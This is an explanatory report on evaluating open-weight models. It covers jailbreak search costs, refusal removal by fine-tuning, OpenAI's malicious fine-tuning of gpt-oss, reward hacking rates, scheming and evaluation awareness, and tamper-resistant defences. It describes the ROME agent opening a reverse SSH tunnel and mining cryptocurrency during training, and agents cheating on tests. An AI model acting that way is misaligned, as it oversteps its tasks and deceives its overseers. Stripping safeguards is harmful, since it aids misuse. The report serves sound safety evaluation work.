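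CAISI describes its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse, because they measure only what people can get through prompting, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak is a more useful measure for a closed model, because attackers can't change its weights. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

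Hijacking results remain useful after release because the person running the agent wants it to resist. Kolter makes a similar point in iAfrica's report, saying that a company that plans to host an open-weight model itself needs to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. But the results apply only to the version the evaluators tested. An operator who fine-tunes the model on the company's own data or runs it at lower precision could weaken its resistance without noticing, so they would need to test it again.

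## Testing for harmful behaviour that nobody requested

An agent can do damage even when its user is honest and no outsider has planted instructions in its input. Suppose the shop owner again asks an agent to fix the date bug in the booking code. The agent could hard-code the answers the tests expect, which is reward hacking. It could exceed its assigned scope by changing the payment settings, which the owner never mentioned. It could falsely report that it ran the tests, which is deception. It could also deliberately weaken the code while appearing to cooperate, which is sabotage. Researchers call it scheming when a model covertly pursues a goal its user or developer would not accept.

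Evaluators have to give the agent ordinary work and watch whether it does anything harmful without being asked. Evaluation awareness makes this harder, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

### Unsanctioned actions during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba team discovered such behaviour by accident while training ROME, an open-source agent model based on Qwen3. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time.

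The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and according to the logs, the agent had started the steps that led to it. In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a computer remotely. In a reverse tunnel, the inside machine makes the connection, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also used some of the project's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of the agent's tasks or necessary to complete them.

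The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, and concludes that current models are badly underdeveloped in safety and controllability. The cause is uncertain. A reward for passing tests gives no credit for mining, but training can make the useless steps in a successful attempt more likely along with the useful ones. The agent may have learned tunnelling from its training data, which included system administration examples from developer forums. Or it may have run malicious code from one of the many public repositories used to build its tasks. The account of the episode in *Let It Flow* describes the logs without quoting them and does not give the number of attempts affected, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

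In response, the team collected scenarios covering safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness, which includes leaving an honest record of what the agent did. It also built an automated system that hides hazards in the prompt, code repository or tools of ordinary tasks. For example, an agent editing code might find that changing a protected system file looks like the quickest solution. The team then produced trajectories in which an agent completes such tasks safely and used them in post-training. The description of this data gives no rates of unsafe behaviour before and after, so it does not show how well the training worked.

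### How evaluators elicit and grade the behaviour

In a scenario test, the evaluator gives the agent a normal task with an opportunity to misbehave. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on tasks that require several tool calls. An agent can misbehave by skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from information stored near the task, or tampering with a function used in the evaluation. Some tasks stand alone and others form chains, with longer chains representing longer work.

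The evaluator then has to decide which attempts count as cheating. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods on programming problems where agents could easily copy in the expected answers or edit the test files. The methods were checking for edited test files, running extra tests that the agent had not seen, and having a language model judge the attempts. The study checked all three against human review. The language model was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the extra tests improved detection only slightly.

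Cheating is harder to judge when the instructions neither allow nor forbid a shortcut. The measured cheating rate then depends on where the evaluator draws the line, so rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which may also make cheating harder to detect.

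It also helps to know whether the model noticed the problem before it acted. *SayDo* (2026) tests models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, on hazardous tasks in settings that range from chat to control of a simulated robot. For each unsafe action, the researchers check whether the model's earlier output or reasoning flagged the hazard, mentioned it without treating it as one, or showed no sign of it. A model that overlooks a hazard needs better perception or knowledge, while one that flags the hazard and carries on has a different fault.

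Fixed scenarios cover only the situations their designers thought of. In an automated audit, a language model invents the situation, plays the user and simulates the tools, adapting its approach over many turns. Another model grades the transcript. This method covers far more situations. However, the auditing model tries to provoke harmful behaviour, so an audit can show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary work. The simulated tool results may also look artificial, which could let the tested model recognise the test.

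Rare behaviour requires a very large number of runs. As with failed hijacking attempts, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the rate of misbehaviour. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an approximate upper limit for p after n clean runs:

p ≈ 3 / n

After a hundred clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. If ROME opened tunnels that rarely, most scenario tests would have missed it.

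### Reward hacking in open and closed models

Gray Swan has tested 20 models to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with those that iAfrica reports for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating, per cent |
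|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Closed | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8 |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But UA.News reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, so the open models' rates must be below 50.9 per cent.

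The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so each scenario contributes up to 4 points, and a gap of a few points near the top of the ranking could come from a single scenario. A score above 50 per cent requires some cheating in at least 13 scenarios.

The open models tested cheat more than the best closed ones, but this doesn't show that openness causes cheating. Publishing a model's weights does not change how it behaves, and the scores of Google's three closed models in the table range across almost 55 points. The developer's training is a more likely cause than its release policy. Open-weight developers may put less effort into preventing reward hacking, but this test includes too few of them to establish that.

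Experiments on open models show how training can produce the habit. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks with exploitable checks. Both models learned to cheat, and also did so in differently structured environments they had not been trained on. The cheating did not turn into more extreme misbehaviour, but a developer whose training environments contain many loopholes could still end up with a model that looks for loopholes elsewhere.

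Model families differ in how readily they learn to cheat on coding problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating, gpt-oss models began cheating on other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Although both families have open weights, a result for one is a poor guide to the other.

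### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and let m₁ and m₂ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and does not suspect one. The measured rate is:

s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₂

If a model suspects a test in 60 per cent of runs, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of those runs and 10 per cent of the rest, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 4.6 per cent. In real use, the rate would be close to 10 per cent if the model almost never suspected a test.

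The bias can also go the other way, because a model that expects to be graded may try harder to satisfy the grader. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 trajectories on biology benchmarks in which Kimi K3 constantly referred to a "grader", even where none existed. Much of K3's reasoning was about what the evaluation's writer might want, which LatchBio had not noticed in any other model. Such a model might be more likely to cheat in a test than in real work. But K3's mentions of graders may be a habit left by reinforcement learning. It would then reason the same way for real users, and the test result would also apply to real work.

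*SayDo* counts the hazardous-task episodes in which the model's reasoning shows that it suspects a test, and does the same for harmless tasks as a comparison. Because this counting involves judgement, the hazardous-task reasoning is labelled in three ways: with one classifier model, with the same classifier under a revised prompt that also counts hedged suspicion, and with a different classifier under the revised prompt. If the three rates differ widely, the measured rate depends about as much on the definition or the classifier as on the model being tested.

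Before Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined it for scheming, evaluation awareness and sabotage. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports one conclusion for Apollo and three other outside testers, without giving the number of scenarios or any rates. It states that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models or, where relevant, no meaningfully weaker safeguards.

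The standard compares Inkling with other open models, so Inkling could scheme as often as they do and still meet it. The standard's wording also suits tests of biology or cyber skills better than tests for scheming, which measure what a model tends to do more than what it can do.

Apollo has published more about some closed models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 26 evaluations for GPT-5 and reports that the model behaved deceptively in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about the purpose of evaluations. Separate results for each type of scenario would be even more useful, because a pooled conclusion like the one for Inkling hides differences between them. In other Apollo tests, described in *All Science Papers*, more capable models schemed more on average, but some of them schemed significantly less on certain tasks and significantly more on others.

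### What access to the weights adds

Anyone can repeat and extend the tests on Inkling because its weights are public. Developers of closed models often return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none. *SayDo* can measure evaluation awareness only in episodes where the model returned its reasoning. Someone running an open-weight model sees every token it generates. After Yudelson and Ivanov's training, for example, gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before it cheated.

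A model's reasoning text does not reliably show why it acts. In some of the experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model learned to exploit the tests while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Searching the reasoning for signs of cheating would have missed this.

Researchers with the weights can also look at activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. To study evaluation awareness, they can run the model on many known tests and many real tasks, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other:

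v = average for tests − average for real tasks

The result, v, is a direction in activation space. The further a new episode's activations lie along it, the more the episode resembles a test to the model. Researchers can subtract some of v while the model works and see whether its behaviour changes. If the cheating rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the original test probably understated how often the model cheats.

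Tests may be shorter or tidier than real tasks, so v may mostly capture those differences rather than suspicion. Researchers can check for this by matching the two groups of tasks closely. Changing the activations can also make the model worse at everything, which researchers can check for by subtracting a random direction of the same size.

Open weights also make exact replication possible. A sceptic can run the same weights on the same task, restart from any step and change one detail, such as a sentence revealing that the task is a test. With a hosted model, the developer may have replaced the version that the original evaluators used. After DeepSeek redirected V4-Pro requests to a newer model, evaluators could no longer repeat earlier tests of V4-Pro through its API, but they could still do so with a downloaded copy of the weights. Exact replication also requires the same serving software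 and settings, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and alter the rest of a long trajectory.

Outsiders could test ROME's published weights for tunnelling in an isolated sandbox. But the team designed its safety data to remove such behaviour, so finding none in the finished model would reveal little about the version that set off the firewall. To test that version, researchers would need a copy of the weights from the time of the incident.

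### The dispute over loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Tse and colleagues leave it out of the risks they identify in Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

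Their claim is only about whether publishing the weights adds to loss-of-control risk. They still adopt a companion framework's limits for unacceptable outcomes, which cover loss of control. Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, tracks this risk in models from 15 developers.

Much of the evidence fits their position. ROME took its unrequested actions during training, on its developer's own servers, and two closed models had the highest known cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. The most capable models are closed, so a serious loss of control might well happen first with one of them.

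The opposing argument starts from the fact that developers give up monitoring and enforceable corrections when they release a model, which Tse and colleagues acknowledge. They also list the ability to game monitoring after deployment among the flaws that can spread from a base model to the products built on it. A model with that ability would be harder to control.

Suppose a fault makes an agent take a harmful, unrequested action once in 100,000 tasks, and people run a million tasks a day. That is ten incidents a day. If a developer hosts the model and corrects the fault after three days, there will be 30 incidents. If the weights are open and half the tasks still run on uncorrected copies for the rest of the year, there will be about 1,840 by the end of it. These numbers are invented, but they show that how long a fault persists can matter more than how often it occurs.

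Self-hosting users may also be slower to notice harmful behaviour. Alibaba had a firewall that reported unusual traffic and staff who investigated it, but a small company may not have either. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt is probably not enough to make up for this lack of monitoring. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that such instructions gave only superficial protection in tests of agents that modify themselves as they work.

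A defender of the framework could reply that most such incidents would not amount to loss of control. For example, a server's owner can switch off an agent that is mining cryptocurrency on it. To show that open release worsens loss of control, critics would need evidence that uncorrected copies cause harm that their operators cannot stop, or do not notice until it is too late. But if nobody monitors those copies, few incidents will come to light, so the lack of evidence is only weak support for leaving the risk out.

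Better evidence would come from running the same model on similar tasks, both on its developer's service and on machines that other people run. Researchers would need to know how often the model took harmful actions that nobody had requested, how long these went unnoticed, and whether anyone had trouble stopping them. Cloud companies could supply some of this information, because their firewalls can record suspicious traffic from any model. Counting how many operators install a corrected version after a fault becomes public would also help. If self-hosted copies caused no more incidents than copies on the developer's service, and their operators stopped them just as quickly, Tse and colleagues would have good grounds to keep loss of control out of the framework. If the incidents lasted much longer or the agents resisted being stopped, the framework's rule would require adding it.

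## Testing what the weights can do after someone alters them

Prompt-based refusal tests such as CAISI's give only a lower bound on how much misuse a model allows, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The tests also don't measure the effect of further training on a harmful task, which might make the model more capable of it. To find the worst misuse the weights allow, an evaluator has to alter them and repeat the tests.

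### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as a model's effective dangerous capability with its safeguards stripped, minus the same capability with them intact. "Effective" means that the model both agrees to help and gets the answer right. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. It therefore measures the two parts on separate sets of questions and multiplies them:

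effective dangerous capability = compliance × accuracy

Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy comes from harmless multiple-choice questions on related knowledge.

As shipped, most of the Llama 3 models the team tested complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous biology requests. With their safety training stripped out, they complied with up to 95 per cent. Their accuracy barely changed, ranging from about 55 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta's safety training had made the models refuse requests without removing the information needed to answer them.

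If stripping raises compliance from 5 to 95 per cent in both the smallest and the largest model, the largest model's product of accuracy and compliance rises from 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04, to 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. That is a gap of about 0.77, compared with about 0.50 for the smallest model. This comparison overstates the danger of the small model, because random guessing scores 25 per cent on questions with four options. If guessing counts as zero, the smallest model's accuracy becomes 40 per cent and the largest's 80 per cent, and the largest model's gap is twice the smallest's instead of one and a half times. The product may also be too high for any model that knows the harmless facts but does badly on the dangerous questions, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge.

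A model can be unsafe even if the gap between its shipped and stripped versions is small. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks, so stripping its safeguards would not help an attacker with them, and the gap would be zero. The stripped model's capability matters most for a release decision. The gap measures how far off an evaluator would be after testing only the shipped version.

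### What it costs to remove refusals

Removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Anthropic has since done the same to GLM-5.3, which is more than ten times as large. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic thinks an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. The altered model refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90 per cent, and did no worse on science questions. Tom's Hardware puts the refusal rate of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash at 14 per cent after alteration.

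Anthropic tried three techniques in simulated scenarios, 50 times each, and altering the weights was the most effective. Fasano and colleagues report success rates from 64 to 100 per cent, and no successes against safeguarded Claude models. But Vonk says two of the three techniques need access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. The comparison with Claude therefore reflects the protection from keeping the weights private as well as any difference in refusal training.

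Whatever refusal training Z.ai added during its two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 did not survive the alteration.

Only one person has to alter the weights, since everyone else can download the result and run it on the same hardware as legitimate users. Tse and colleagues point out that a single altered copy can reach many users, and modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

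### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Testing a model after removing its refusals does not show how much more dangerous further training could make it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI investigated this by training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as it could make it, then testing the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

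They imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch. Such resources are not unusual. At the $2 per GPU hour that Anthropic's figures imply, the work on INTELLECT-3 would have cost at most about $1.5 million.

OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version learned to use a web browser while answering specialist questions and finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in an isolated container with a terminal and security software. OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions and kept the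 professional-level challenges for the final test.

OpenAI mainly compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests and the ordinary version for the cyber tests, where it refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. The company also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

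The table shows how the altered gpt-oss did in biology. The last row covers tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 1 point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | No clear difference |
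| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 |

A test of the shipped model can be misleading about what the weights can do. On Gryphon Free Response, which requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the shipped model scored zero because it refused, while the altered one exceeded the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. On the tests of finding faults in protocols, however, the altered model scored below the experts even after training aimed at that skill.

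In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but chance could explain the gain, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints, so that test can't show which model is the most dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on successful attempts and having the model choose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than 4 percentage points.

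A plausible explanation for the contrast with biology is that much of the biology gain came from removing refusals and improving browser use. The shipped gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent of attempts. Most failures involved general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which OpenAI had already trained extensively before release.

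An attacker could solve more challenges by retrying, but would need many attempts. OpenAI estimated that it would take 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set at least once. Making that many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it would be conspicuous on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI cites this as one of its reasons for the release. The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training. OpenAI therefore did not measure how dangerous an attacker could have made DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.

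### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities, as long as OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as implemented, possibly because METR counts one as only partly addressed.

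| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR considered six of the 17 recommendations urgent, and OpenAI implemented five of those. One concerned ProtocolQA, a test where an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test, reran every model, and added the training on faulty protocols, which resembles the test more closely.

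The remaining urgent recommendation was to state clearly what results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share those thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

Without the thresholds, outsiders can check how the models rank but not the conclusion that none of them is High. This weakens the comparison with o3, because matching o3 leaves a comfortable margin only if o3 is far below High. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, since it had exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The altered gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, so its margin might also be small.

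METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, although METR says its conclusions did not change. The published criticism of the thresholds suggests that OpenAI did not use its right of approval to suppress unfavourable findings, though readers can't confirm this.

### Attackers and tools that the study did not cover

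METR notes that the study did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights. Someone with far less money could then build on that model, and the original developer would have tested neither step.

Post-training made GLM-5.3 much better at exploitation than GLM-5.2, so OpenAI's small cyber gain can't be a general limit on what later training adds. OpenAI's 264 challenges included no real-world examples of previously unknown flaws, which may partly explain the difference between the two gains. Another company with Z.ai's resources might have achieved a comparable gain by training GLM-5.2's published weights, which is a reason to take better-resourced actors seriously.

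OpenAI also used fairly simple harnesses. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents did better when the harness tracked their progress and passed subtasks to other agents. Developers will keep improving harnesses, and anyone with an old copy of gpt-oss can use them. Evaluators cannot test future harnesses, but they could measure how much a model gains from several current ones and allow for a similar gain later. An attacker would often switch to a newer open model instead, so later harnesses matter most for models that remain popular because they are small and cheap to run.

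When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since described such a test for Inkling. It trained variants of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests. According to Thinking Machines, the variants provided no new help in these fields and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

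Thinking Machines gives no scores or margins of error, so readers cannot tell how close the comparison was. It calls the study a test of worst-case capabilities, but describes only training the models to comply. In its own study, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. If Thinking Machines did no such training, its result applies to an attacker who removes Inkling's refusals, but is little evidence about one who also has specialist data and a large budget.

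### Training a model to resist alteration

After pretraining, some developers try to add safeguards that will survive changes to the weights. They use either unlearning, which aims to erase specific knowledge from a finished model, or training meant to make later harmful fine-tuning less effective. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail.

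Casper and colleagues report that attackers can undo the effects of leading unlearning and safety-training methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Papers that introduce new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

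Some of this difference comes from the units, since 10,000 examples amount to only about 310 steps if each step uses 32 examples. But outside researchers have also broken defences by changing the attack slightly. Dombrowski and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to the fine-tuning settings can be enough to remove safeguards that supposedly resist tampering. A defence trained against one kind of attack may resist only that kind. Defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes developers less likely to use them.

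Attackers can also alter a model without training it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests recent defences against such attacks and concludes that the defences improve ordinary safety but leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. It proposes a form of safety training that accounts for one of these attacks, and reports that adding it to existing defences makes both that attack and fine-tuning less successful. Earlier defences also did well in their designers' tests, so this one needs testing by people who want to break it.

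An evaluator should therefore ask how much time and money it would take to defeat a defence with the best attack anyone can find. The number of steps is a poor measure of either, because, as Casper and colleagues observe, even an attack requiring thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

Developers can also screen the pretraining data to remove documents on chosen subjects, such as biological weapons, so that the finished model has less dangerous knowledge to expose. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study by O'Brien and colleagues, the screening took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues. However, it also removed many harmless documents.

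*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It cites O'Brien and colleagues, who found that undoing the filtering could take up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens. That is orders of magnitude more compute than attackers need to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

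Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens would still cost little for a well-funded attacker. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, such as GLM-5, the formula 6ND gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, that would take about 60 chip-hours, or $120 at $2 an hour. A real attack would cost more, because fine-tuning is often less efficient than pretraining and the first attempt may fail. A larger model might also need a different number of tokens.

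Finding the text may be harder than paying for the computing. At about three quarters of a word per token, 305 million tokens equals more than 2,000 long books. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. A novice might not know which documents are useful, and a specialist who could choose them would need less help from the model.

Filtering has also worked in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters made them worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was stronger in the larger models. This is encouraging because larger models might have been better at working out the missing information from the remaining data, although even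 the largest of these models is much smaller than GLM-5.3.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. For comparison, it used o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well on biology tests.

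This does not contradict the results from stricter filtering. Halving a dataset leaves many facts in it, because a fact that appears in 100 documents will probably still appear in about 50. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they also list restoring the filtered documents, which they did not try, among the methods that could have made the model more dangerous.

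A model that has not learned about a subject can still answer questions about it from a document. Casper and colleagues report that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An agent with a search tool might find such a document itself. Some unlearning methods reduced the released model's ability to answer from documents, but attackers could undo this with further training.

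It is less certain how well a filtered agent would find the right documents. Human experts search more effectively than novices because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large ones. An evaluator could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same browser and long research task, on a harmless substitute subject. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would still offer some protection against an agent with internet access.

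### Why filtering suits specialised knowledge better than hacking

Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as the conditions under which a procedure works. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily infer them. A developer can remove such documents without making the model noticeably worse at everyday tasks. The company treats this as a hypothesis, because a sufficiently capable model might work out some of what the developer removed.

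Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering pretraining data works best when it covers an entire field. It has been less durable for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies, such as producing toxic text or refusing harmful requests. A model can learn either tendency from a few examples, so keeping those examples out of pretraining does little to stop someone from training the model on them later.

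Offensive cyber skill is harder to isolate, because developing an exploit involves many of the same steps as ordinary debugging. A developer could remove articles about hacking, but the model would still learn most of these steps from general programming data. Removing that data too would ruin the model as a coding agent. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

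Filtering the pretraining data also doesn't prevent a model from gaining dangerous skills in post-training, as GLM-5.3 did in building exploits. Z.ai might have made the released model less dangerous by leaving out the environments in which it practised finding vulnerabilities, but an outsider could build similar environments and train the model in them.

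## How test results feed the decision to release weights

Developers use tampering tests to estimate the most harm an outsider could do by altering a model's weights. They then decide whether to keep the weights private, based on how severe that harm is and how much it adds to the harm attackers could already do with models they can download.

The case for withholding weights is strongest when the model, after modification, is both dangerous and well ahead of what attackers already have. A model that builds working exploits is dangerous, but releasing it adds little risk if an equally good one is already on Hugging Face. Another model might be twice as good as its rivals at planning a laboratory procedure and still not be good enough to help anyone.

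### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that this comparison needs a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

Whether releasing a model's weights appears to give attackers new capabilities can depend on the baseline. On Z.ai's Hugging Face page, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 32.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5 78.0. GLM-5.3 therefore scores 22 points higher than Kimi K3, which people could already download, but lower than Fable 5, the best closed model. The open baseline is the right one for most attackers, because Fable 5 has cyber safeguards for ordinary customers. A closed model should count towards the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use it to do harm.

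Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual increase. Suppose developers accept any release that adds no more than 5 per cent to the existing risk, and ten releases in a row each add 2 per cent. All ten pass, yet the total rises by 22 per cent:

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

If the developers had applied the same 5 per cent limit to the total change since the starting point, the third release would have failed, because three successive 2 per cent increases compound to about 6 per cent.

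Nobody can measure the risk of misuse to within 2 per cent, and the actual steps between successive open models are larger than that. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about ten weeks, and the best open score on ExploitBench more than doubled in that time, though differences in harness may account for some of the rise. A developer whose next model scores 56 per cent can now say that it adds less than two points to the best open score.

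A fixed baseline can become outdated, because the same capability may become less dangerous as defenders patch their systems. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release, but don't say how often or from what starting date. A developer could report the increase since the last release and since a fixed date, and explain any allowance it makes for better defences.

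### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues published a framework in November 2026 to set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Developers using it consider four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What the developer assesses | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what oversight | People can use it anywhere, and the developer can't enforce limits |
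| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, including accidents | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do, especially skills an attacker would otherwise lack | The developer must count what a well-resourced outsider could add by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover from it | Defenders get the model too |

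The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when releasing it would create more danger than society can absorb, so the same weights might be unacceptable today and acceptable after hospitals and power companies have improved their defences.

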